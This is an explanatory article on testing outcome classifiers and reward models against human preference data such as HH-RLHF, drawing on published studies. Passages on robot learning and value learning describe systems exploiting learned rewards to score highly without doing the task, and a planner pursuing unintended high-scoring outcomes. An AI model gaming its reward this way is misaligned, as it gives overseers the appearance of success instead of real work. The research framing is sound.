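# Testing learned outcome classifiers on human preference data when labels are few and noisy

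## The classifier, the preference data and the question between them

An outcome classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a result is acceptable. The result may be the final state of a task, a finished piece of work or a single reply from an AI assistant. Developers want such models because people cannot read everything an assistant writes. A classifier can filter replies, rank them or supply the signal for further training.

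Developers need to check a classifier before relying on it. They can do this without collecting new data by using existing large collections of paired replies in which a person recorded which of the two was better. The classifier's pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply the person picked, with ties counted as one half.

Testing is difficult because the classifier and the comparisons usually come from different sources. The classifier may have learned from a few dozen labels about one quality, such as honesty, while the people who made the comparisons were often answering a different question. They also sometimes made mistakes or disagreed with each other.

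### Three kinds of model and one medical question

Suppose a person asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medicine. One reply warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of those drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Another says ibuprofen is fine with any prescription.

An outcome classifier takes the question and one reply and returns the probability that the reply is acceptable overall. It might return 0.9 for the warning and 0.1 for the false reassurance. A value classifier is an outcome classifier for one named value, such as harmlessness or honesty. In a third reply, the assistant admits that it does not know and recommends a pharmacist. A good value classifier for honesty would score that reply near 1, while an outcome classifier might score it 0.5 because it is honest but not very helpful.

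A reward model learns from comparisons instead of from labels on single replies. Annotators, often paid crowdworkers, see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. The model learns to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) describe a reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head, meaning a last layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. Some papers, including Anthropic's, use the name "preference model" instead. A reward model might give the ibuprofen warning 1.2 and the false reassurance 0.2. These scores are not probabilities, and they don't show whether either reply is good enough to send.

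It is easy to find cases where a reward model and a value classifier for honesty should disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested its reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model matched the intended answer 86% of the time. In its three confident errors, the better reply admitted ignorance while the worse reply sounded thorough but contained misleading information. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The model gave a much higher score to an answer that mentioned a web search and gave the wrong number of electors than to one that amounted to "I don't know, try Google". A classifier for honesty alone ought to reverse that ranking, although many users would find neither reply satisfactory.

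The term "outcome reward model" also causes confusion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this kind of model from the usual reward model, which learns from comparisons. Researchers often use the term for a model that checks final answers in mathematics. The verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) is an early example. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 100 solutions from a language model and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The verifier learned to output the probability that a new solution is correct. Some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, so the labels contained false positives.

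Such a verifier fits the definition of an outcome classifier, but its labels are unusually easy to produce, because a program can compare final answers with an answer key and generate a hundred labels per problem. Medical advice, tact and honesty have no answer key, so a person has to read and judge each reply. Classifiers for these qualities therefore often have few labels to learn from.

### From comparisons to scores

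To turn choices into numbers, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

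With the ibuprofen scores above, r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.2. The exponent is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 88% if A's score were 2 higher than B's.

To train the model, the developer starts with recorded choices and adjusts the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the warning. If the annotator chose the false reassurance, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

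The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A reward of −4 or 17 therefore doesn't, by itself, indicate whether a reply is good or bad. This is the main technical difference from an outcome classifier, where a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean that about nine in ten replies with that score are acceptable.

The formula also requires score gaps to add up, so people who prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time must prefer A to C 88% of the time. This is a strong assumption, and real preferences need not satisfy it. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex. The formula can still be a useful approximation. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs by score gap and compared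 the formula's predictions with annotators' choices. The predictions matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that it was right somewhat more often than its scores implied.

Developers then use the scores to train an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT:

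1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which reply they would prefer.
3. The language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its replies earned higher scores.

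The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

Anthropic's version in 2022 skipped the imitation of human-written replies but otherwise worked much the same way. The assistant's reward was the reward model's score minus a small penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting behaviour. The penalty was 0.001 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of that drift. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it might be unnecessary.

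Comparisons have other uses. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several replies and the system keeps those the reward model scores highest, without training the assistant further. In direct preference optimization, developers train the assistant on the chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The best-known public preference dataset is HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback"), which Anthropic built for the 2022 work just described. Crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker wrote a message and picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

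The task had two versions. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for advice or for help with writing or planning, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (known as red-teaming), for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. Picking the more harmful reply let workers continue a successful attack as far as possible, but it also meant that red-teaming conversations tended to become more harmful from turn to turn.

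Anthropic gave workers no fixed definition of "harmful". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion paper, called harm "a complex and subjective concept" and left the decision to each worker. Workers got more guidance on helpfulness, including warnings about invented statistics and web addresses. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. HH-RLHF therefore has no separate labels for honesty, which is one factor in the choices about helpfulness, and annotators had limited means of judging it.

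The data arrived in three batches as the models improved.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting among its replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
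| Online | Assistants trained with reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly over about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

These rounded figures add up to 162,000 comparisons, close to the 160,800 pairs Revel and colleagues counted in the public version. Nearly three quarters concern helpfulness. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons come from the base batch, so they show how people judged the project's earliest and weakest model on adversarial prompts.

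The same classifier's score can differ by several points depending on which batch supplies the test pairs. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all three batches and tested it on held-out pairs. It matched the recorded choice in 74% of pairs from the base batch, 70% from the rejection-sampling batch and 67% from the online batch. Choosing between replies became harder as the replies improved.

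At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the HH-RLHF preference data. Anthropic reviewed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a selected group for the rest of the project. It did not filter workers by how often they agreed with other people's choices. Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and that variety would make up for lighter checking. The red-teaming data was similarly concentrated, with about 50 of about 300 workers producing around 80% of the attacks. A classifier's agreement with HH-RLHF is therefore largely agreement with a few dozen US-based crowdworkers.

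The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, on a scale with no option for a tie. The instructions for the helpfulness task were to use the buttons near the middle when two replies were about equally good. Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. The dataset therefore probably contains fewer close comparisons than the conversations did. Because of the equal weighting, a pair in which one reply is dangerous counts as much as a pair in which one reply is slightly clumsy.

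In the harmlessness half, workers picked the more harmful reply, but the public data label the two replies "chosen" and "rejected", so somebody who knew only the collection procedure could easily take "chosen" to mean more harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, treats the chosen reply as the *less* harmful one. Results from Revel and colleagues fit that reading. They compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained with HH-RLHF and one without it. Other features being equal, the version without it scored harmless text 0.85 points below harmful text, and the version with it scored harmless text 2.09 points above. If "chosen" meant more harmful, training on the data should have lowered the score of harmless text relative to harmful text. Reading the labels backwards would turn a pair accuracy of 62% into 38%.

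"Less harmful" is also a relative judgement. An annotator who sees two bad replies still has to pick one, so the chosen reply may be one that no outcome classifier should accept. The audit found this in many conversations.

### How far public comparisons represent today's assistants

Anthropic used HH-RLHF to train AI assistants for research in 2022. By late 2024, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, more than a thousand papers had cited it and developers had used it to train more than 200 models. It is a natural test set because it is widely used, large and free, and its makers described how they collected it. Its wide use does not make it a sample of the comparisons used to train current commercial assistants.

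Companies keep most of those comparisons private. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best of the few fully open examples. Part of the reason is commercial, since a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and contracts often restrict the buyer from releasing the data. Companies normally keep their instructions to annotators private as well. A laboratory may publish a document about how its assistant should behave, but outsiders cannot trace its influence through the annotators' choices to the finished model.

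Businesses still buy human comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users vote between two replies, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. But these are new comparisons between current models, so a buyer can learn little from them about how crowdworkers judged a much weaker model in 2022.

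*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe, shows how the older data can end up being used. It describes how a team at Amazon turned an open base model into an assistant in eight stages. Most of the reinforcement learning came early and used rewards that are harder to game, such as checks of mathematical answers and tests of code. Only the last stage used a reward model trained on preferences. The team put this stage last and kept it short to limit how long the assistant trained against a learned reward, which is especially easy to exploit.

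For this stage the team considered three public preference datasets and chose HH-RLHF. They began with 112,052 entries, removed those with missing or degenerate replies and kept 75,815 prompts. They used only the prompts for training. The assistant wrote its own replies, and a separate open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them. The team used the original replies and the crowdworkers' choices only to compare the candidate datasets. A 2026 assistant can therefore have HH-RLHF in its training without those choices having directly shaped it.

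The comparison of datasets also shows how much longer replies have become. The chosen replies that the Amazon team kept from HH-RLHF average 79 tokens, or about 60 words. In Arena Human Preference, another of the three candidates, they average 1,055 tokens. The Skywork model gave HH-RLHF's chosen replies an average score of −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Chang and colleagues note that the negative signs mean little by themselves, because such scores have no zero point that different datasets share. The gap is more informative, because it shows that a recent reward model still scores the chosen replies higher on average, so the old choices carry some signal that newer models can detect. Results on HH-RLHF can't show whether a classifier that does well on 60-word replies would also do well on answers of several hundred words.

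One recipe does not represent the whole industry, and a company with its own annotators may work quite differently. HH-RLHF is a well-documented record of how certain people judged certain models at a certain time. A classifier's agreement with it is evidence about the classifier, but only indirect evidence about how the classifier would handle a current assistant's output.

### The meaning of 62%

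Suppose a classifier trained on a few dozen labelled replies reaches a pair accuracy of 62% on HH-RLHF. Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier seems to have learned something, though not much. Its accuracy is well below the 74% that the reward model trained on all three batches of the data reached on the base batch. But Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and by that standard the classifier does nearly as well as a careful human reader.

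Suppose a classifier learned from a few labels agrees with human preference data on 62% of pairs. The 38% on which they disagree are as hard to interpret as the agreements. If the classifier measures honesty and the annotator was choosing the more helpful reply, both may be right about the same pair. In other pairs, the annotator made a mistake, or the two replies were so close that a second annotator would have chosen differently. In some, the classifier is wrong, perhaps because it learned from its few labels to reward long or polite replies. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is unclear what 62% agreement shows about the classifier.

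## Learning a classifier from a few labelled examples

A developer who wants a classifier for one quality, such as honesty in medical replies, can often afford only a few hundred labels. Whether that is enough depends largely on what the classifier's underlying language model has already learned.

### What a few labels can and cannot settle

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, with one list for each token at each layer. In a small model, a list may hold about a thousand numbers. The model learns to produce activations while it learns to predict text, and they carry information about grammar, topic, sentiment and, to some extent, whether a statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The developer adjusts only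 these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

If accurate medical replies and false reassurances already produce clearly different activations in a model, the labels only need to pick out that distinction from the many the model represents, not teach it what medical accuracy is. A few dozen labels may be enough. If the model doesn't represent the distinction, or represents it in a form that a linear boundary can't separate, a linear probe will do badly even with many labels.

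A few labels can fit several different classifiers. Suppose the developer labels 20 replies about medicines, and the ten acceptable ones all happen to recommend asking a pharmacist, while the other ten don't mention one. A probe that detects accuracy fits these labels perfectly, and so does a probe that detects the word "pharmacist". The two probes disagree about accurate replies that don't mention a pharmacist and false replies that do, but the 20 examples include neither kind, so they can't show which probe is right.

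A linear probe that reads a thousand activations per reply can almost always separate up to 1,001 replies perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on 500 training replies is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything. Developers test probes on held-out labelled examples, and they often penalise large weights to favour simpler boundaries. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If every acceptable reply in both sets mentions a pharmacist and no unacceptable reply does, a probe that detects only those mentions will still pass the test.

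### Success classifiers in robot learning

Robotics researchers had the same difficulty with physical tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and although a person can see at a glance whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box, a robot with only camera images has no simple way to measure it. Researchers therefore collected images of successful outcomes, trained a classifier to tell them apart from other images, and rewarded the robot according to the classifier's estimated probability of success. This kind of success classifier is an outcome classifier for states of the physical world.

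When the classifier's score is the reward, reinforcement learning steers the robot towards whatever scores highly, including states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the score may be wrong. The robot can then collect high rewards without doing the task, which researchers call exploiting the classifier. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a fixed training set could prevent this only if it included failures from the whole range of possible states.

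Their remedy was to put a small number of questions to a person while the robot practised:

1. A person supplies examples of success, and the researchers train a first classifier.
2. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps with the classifier's score as its reward.
3. The system finds the highest-scoring new image since the last question and shows it to the person, who answers whether it is a success.
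4. The system adds the answer to the training data and updates the classifier, and the robot resumes practice.

Methods for choosing which examples a person should label often pick the ones the classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Labels on uncertain images improve the classifier's overall accuracy, but the robot exploits only false positives, which are images with high scores.

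The researchers also adapted an earlier technique, VICE, which uses the states the robot visits as examples of failure. This lowers the scores of those states unless they resemble the examples of success. The researchers tested each approach on three tasks with a real robot arm, using 80 images of success per task and ten trials of each trained robot.

| How the classifier learned | Mug pushed onto a coaster | Cloth draped over a box | Book placed on a shelf |
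|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks, even with only ten trials. The person answered only 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, while the robot took between 6,200 and 25,000 steps. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to label the replies that a classifier scores highest while the assistant trains against it. HH-RLHF can't supply those labels, because its replies come from other models.

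Another approach is to make the classifier less confident about unfamiliar states. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary training may place a sharp boundary anywhere between the known successes and the known failures. In a maze with successes at the exit and failures near the start, the classifier might give almost every position in between a score near zero. The robot then gets no indication that it is making progress.

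Their alternative scores a new state s by training the classifier twice, once with s labelled as a success and once with s labelled as a failure. Let p₁ be the probability of success at s after training with the success label, and p₀ the probability of failure at s after training with the failure label. The score is:

p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

If s closely resembles many known failures, the classifier can't easily fit a success label to it. For example, if p₁ is 0.1 and p₀ is 0.95, the score is about 0.10. If s is far from all the examples, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is close to 0.5.

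In the simplest case, where the classifier learns about each state separately, Li and colleagues prove that the score equals (G + 1)/(N + G + 2), where G is the number of success examples at that state and N is the number of times the robot has visited it. A state with no visits and no examples scores 1/2, and after eight visits it scores 1/10. Training two classifiers for every state would be far too slow, so the researchers prepared a model that needs only one small adjustment for each label. In simulation, their method outperformed earlier ones on two mazes and five robot tasks.

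Scoring unfamiliar states at one half helps a robot in a maze because it encourages the robot to explore. A developer filtering medical advice would instead use that score to send unfamiliar replies to a person.

Robot researchers also showed that examples of success are not enough to determine how likely success is. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, write the relationship using Bayes' rule:

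P(success given state) = P(state given success) × P(success) / P(state)

Images of success give information about P(state given success), but not about P(state), which is how often the person was in that state whether or not the task succeeded. Suppose there are 100 images of a finished task, 50 from method A and 50 from method B. The same images could come from a person who tried A 50 times and B 500 times, in which case A always works and B works one time in ten, or from a person who tried A 500 times and B 50 times, in which case the reverse is true.

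This can mislead a robot. A person who tidies a room may mostly use shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly handles objects near the floor. The robot could then learn that higher shelves are better, when they were only easier for the person to reach. A collection of good replies with no bad ones has the same weakness, because many of the good replies may be polite only because most replies are polite.

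Any method that learns from successes alone therefore needs an assumption about how the person behaved. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the person visited each state about as often as it appears in the robot's own data. Their method, recursive classification, trains one classifier to predict whether the robot will succeed later, instead of first learning a reward. The training target is 1 for the success examples. For other states, it depends on the classifier's own prediction one step later, so information about success spreads backwards from the finished task. With 200 success examples per task, the method learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, while none of the methods compared with it made any progress on either task. Its probabilities were good enough for choosing actions but poorly calibrated, so a developer couldn't have read 0.9 as a 90% chance of success.

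### From robots to written answers

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for written answers to science questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of 6 to 11 criteria for a good answer. A linear probe takes the activations of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the model processes the question, an answer and one criterion. The probe returns the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The weighted average of these probabilities across the criteria is the reward for training another language model.

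GPT-4o, a larger model, supplied the labels, so the probe's accuracy measures how often it agrees with GPT-4o, not with people. The researchers checked 600 of GPT-4o's labels on a related dataset and agreed with about 91% of them, after weighting the criteria by importance.

The study measured how accuracy, scored as macro-F1, grows with the number of labels. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. Each question had two answers and about 7.5 criteria, which gave roughly 15 labels.

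| Training questions | Approximate number of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 |

Doubling the number of questions from 50 to 100 improved the score more than the next tenfold increase did. When the same small model wrote its verdicts instead, it scored only 0.443. Its activations therefore contained information about the criteria that was missing from its written answers.

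The curve flattens for answers like those in the training set. For answers from two other language models, the unchanged probe's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741. That loss is larger than the gain from using 20 times as many labels. A probe trained on science questions scored 0.718 on medical ones, against 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels. A developer with money for more labels may therefore gain more by labelling new kinds of answers than more of the same kind.

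The small probe worked well as a reward. Xie and colleagues trained a new one on 500 answers, with 3,766 labels that cost about $2.43. Training against it raised a language model's average rubric score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.232 to 0.643. The score reached 0.594 when the reward was written verdicts from a larger model. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained model's answer to the original model's 72 times. The gains were therefore real to human readers, unlike the rewards the robots collected from a classifier trained once. This was one training setup, though, and longer or stronger training might still teach a model to exploit the probe's mistakes.

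The probe with the best test accuracy, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, had a macro-F1 of 0.864, but training against it produced a rubric score of only 0.506, lower than a less accurate probe produced. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left little difference for reinforcement learning to work with.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

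Probes can also multiply a small number of human choices. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, wanted to adapt language models to groups of people who can't supply tens of thousands of comparisons. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect up to 500 pairs in which a person has picked one reply.
2. Run the prompt with each reply through a language model, and record the activations h at the last token from layers around or just past the middle of the network.
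3. Train a linear probe, f(h) = σ(Wh + b), to give chosen replies a score near 1 and rejected replies a score near 0. W holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
4. Score both replies in each of about 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and label the one with the higher score as chosen.
5. Train the assistant on these new labels with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method.

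With h⁺ for the activations of a chosen reply and h⁻ for those of a rejected one, the training penalty, or loss, is:

L = −Σ [log f(h⁺) + log(1 − f(h⁻))]

If the probe gives the chosen reply 0.7 and the rejected reply 0.4, the penalty for that pair is about 0.36 + 0.51, or 0.87. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is about 2.12.

This loss treats every chosen reply as good and every rejected reply as bad, although the person only said that one was better than the other. An excellent reply that narrowly lost gets the same target as a dangerous one. This may partly explain why the probes were 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate at labelling a single reply as chosen or rejected than at comparing two replies.

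Galatolo and Beloucif tested the method on HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, whose labels came from AI models instead of people. They compared the probe with a classifier head, which they trained on the same 500 pairs while fine-tuning parts of the language model. The table shows pair accuracy with Qwen 3 0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
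|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned classifier head | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| The model's own written judgement | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

Neither trained method is better in general. The head was about ten points more accurate on Nectar, and the probe was about five points more accurate on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF they differed by 1.2 points, which is within the probe's 1.6-point margin of error. Accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the method. Larger language models did only slightly better on HH-RLHF, reaching at most 61.5%. The researchers regard the 63% agreement rate between human judges as close to a ceiling, although Anthropic's own reward model scored above it.

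On the two datasets with AI labels, a developer might not need a probe. Written judgements from Qwen 3 14B, a much larger model, matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% in HH-RLHF. The probe was most useful where the labels came from people and a language model's written judgements did not predict them.

On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs whose replies had similar lengths, which is a reason for caution. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that preferences are most subjective on these pairs. But the same pattern would appear if the probe partly relied on length, as the imaginary medical probe relied on the word "pharmacist". Training and testing on pairs of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

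To test whether spreading the labels helps, the researchers trained two assistants using the same 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. One trained on those pairs directly, and the other trained on 50,000 pairs that the probe had labelled. A separate language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, then judged which assistant gave better replies. With Qwen 3 14B as the starting model, the assistant trained on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons, lost 28.6% and tied the rest. It also won more often than it lost with three other starting models, though the margin with Gemma 3 4B was only 38.0% to 37.6%. With the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, it lost slightly more often than it won.

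Using 500 human labels to train the probe gave better results than training the assistant directly on 1,000 with four of the five starting models, but direct training on 2,500 was better with all five. Under DPO, 500 labels used through the probe were therefore about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 used directly, far fewer than the 50,000 labels the probe produced.

These comparisons depend on an AI judge. Qwen 3 14B, a newer model of the same size and family as the judge, didn't agree with HH-RLHF's annotators more often than chance, so those annotators may not have preferred the responses the judge picked. Four human annotators checked some of the study's other comparisons and mostly favoured the same side as the judge. The results also depend heavily on the final training method. A Llama model trained on the probe's labels won 76% of comparisons against a model trained on all 50,000 original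 labels when the method was IPO, but only 21% when it was DPO. Both results used labels from the same kind of probe, so the quality of the finished assistant is a poor measure of the probe's accuracy.

The PRISM dataset records the preferences and backgrounds of people from many countries, including people whose preferences differ from those that companies usually train for. Galatolo and Beloucif compared the average activations for chosen and rejected replies in this dataset. The two averages were clearly apart in pretrained models, but the gap was much smaller or absent after alignment training. On more standard datasets, alignment training widened the gap by up to 40%.

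If this holds up, a developer who wants to learn an under-represented group's preferences should start from a pretrained model rather than a finished assistant. The evidence so far is mainly plots of average positions, with no table of probe accuracies before and after alignment. A probe can sometimes separate two groups of replies whose averages are close together, so the plots don't prove that the information is gone.

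The researchers also tested the whole method on PRISM, using 500 labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24. With three of the four training methods, the resulting models wrote replies closer to those the group had preferred than models trained directly on the group's labels did. DPO was again the exception. The researchers measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which mostly captures similarity of style and content, and did not ask members of the group which replies they liked better.

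### Borrowed comparisons and sparse features

A developer with few labels might find useful ones in other people's datasets. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, trained a model on 849,000 preference pairs from nine datasets to represent the kind of preference each pair expresses. They then took 2,000 pairs about helpfulness and 2,000 about harmlessness from Anthropic's data, and selected 80,000 pairs with the most similar representations from the other datasets. They trained a reward model on the selected pairs and then on Anthropic's pairs.

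With Llama 3 as the starting model, borrowing selected pairs raised pair accuracy from 70.5% to 75.1% on helpfulness and from 71.8% to 75.8% on harmlessness. Borrowing pairs at random raised it by less than one point, so the selection accounted for most of the gain. But the model that made the selection had already been trained on all 86,000 of the Anthropic pairs in the collection. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen borrowed data helps, but leaves open whether a developer with a few thousand labels for a new value could choose the data equally well.

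Using sparse features is another way to reduce the number of labels needed. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, often interpretable, from a very large dictionary. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are active more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones, or the reverse. They kept the top 128 of each kind, measured how strongly each reply's activations point in those 256 features' directions, and trained a small network on these measurements. They used about 1,000 labelled examples for each of three datasets, two about safety and one about truthfulness.

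| Input to the small network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sparse directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Full activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The sparse features didn't improve accuracy over the full activations, and even random directions came within three points. Most of the useful information was spread widely through the language model's activations. The sparse features did slightly better, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, when Liu and colleagues used the classifier to filter data for training an assistant. They attribute this to sparse features changing less between the labelled examples and the model's own text.

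The form of the loss made a bigger difference. Accuracy was 7 to 9 points higher when the researchers trained the network to score the chosen reply above the rejected one than when they trained it to label each reply as good or bad, as Galatolo and Beloucif's probe does. The datasets and models differ, so the same gain might not appear on HH-RLHF, but a loss that compares the two replies is still worth trying when the labels are comparisons.

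Accuracy was over 90% with 1,000 labels on the truthfulness pairs, but about 60% with 500 labels on HH-RLHF. Each truthfulness pair contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one, which is a much clearer distinction than a crowdworker's overall choice between two helpful replies. The number of labels a classifier needs therefore depends heavily on the value being learned and on how consistently the labels express it.

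### The argument that a few examples can't specify a value

Most of these accuracies come from replies that resemble the labelled ones. An older argument holds that the important failures will occur elsewhere. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, quotes and criticises the argument of an earlier post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* It concerns an AI with three parts: a model of the world learned without labels, a classifier that learns from labelled examples which situations are good, and a planner that aims for situations the classifier scores highly. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

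1. People can communicate a value to this AI only through the examples they label.
2. Many different rules fit those examples about equally well, and the intended rule is only one of them.
3. The learning process has no special tendency to choose the rule that people intended.
4. The planner looks for situations with very high scores, and these may be unlike any of the examples, so that the rules disagree about them.
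5. The AI will therefore probably pursue situations that people did not intend.

A comment on a forum post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, illustrates the fourth step. In its example, an AI with superhuman engineering ability has seen millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and other objects, and people ask it to make something like the good ones. A burrito with a microscopic self-replicating machine inside could resemble the good examples in every other respect, and none of the bad examples contains such a machine, so a simple measure of similarity would accept it. Millions more examples wouldn't help, because they would all come from the narrow range of things that people and nature can already produce.

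The third step is the easiest to dispute, because learners favour some rules over others before they see any labels. Steiner gives the example of teaching words to an ancient Roman. A few gestures would convey "horse", because the Roman already has the concept. Potassium-40 would need a long explanation, although it is physically much simpler than a horse. An AI could learn human values from a few examples if those values were as easy for it to represent as "horse" is for the Roman.

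This reply is stronger now than it was in 2019 because pretrained language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and predicting that writing well requires some representation of the concepts people use, including honesty and harm. The results with probes fit this account, since even random directions in a model's activations were enough to classify truthfulness with over 90% accuracy. The post that gave the burrito example expressed doubt that an AI would learn what is safe to eat from scans of burritos alone, and more confidence in one that also saw what happens to people who eat them. A language model is closer to the second case, because its training text includes a great deal about poisoning.

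Steiner raises a problem that remains even with a better starting point. The rule that best predicts people's labels is "whatever people would label as good", which includes their mistakes. A weak learner may not be able to tell this rule from the intended one, but a stronger learner can, and the wrong rule fits the labels better. For example, a classifier that perfectly predicted the choices in HH-RLHF would reward the broken links that its annotators often preferred. More labels of the same kind would only make a classifier better at reproducing such mistakes.

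Having the AI learn what people meant instead of what they labelled may not solve the problem. Steiner tried to develop this idea and concluded that it runs into the original problem again, because the designer must first specify which part of the world counts as "people". The value people intended may also not be fully definite, since much of what they call good depends on context, just as whether something counts as a heap does.

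The argument is weaker against a classifier that only filters or ranks ordinary replies, since those replies mostly resemble the ones people have labelled. It applies more directly to a classifier used as a reward, because training then searches for high scores wherever they occur. The robots that failed every trial had found such scores. New labels on the highest-scoring results fixed that problem because a person could see from a photograph that the mug had missed the coaster. New labels wouldn't help with the burrito if the labeller couldn't detect the machine inside.

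## Testing a classifier of single replies on pairs

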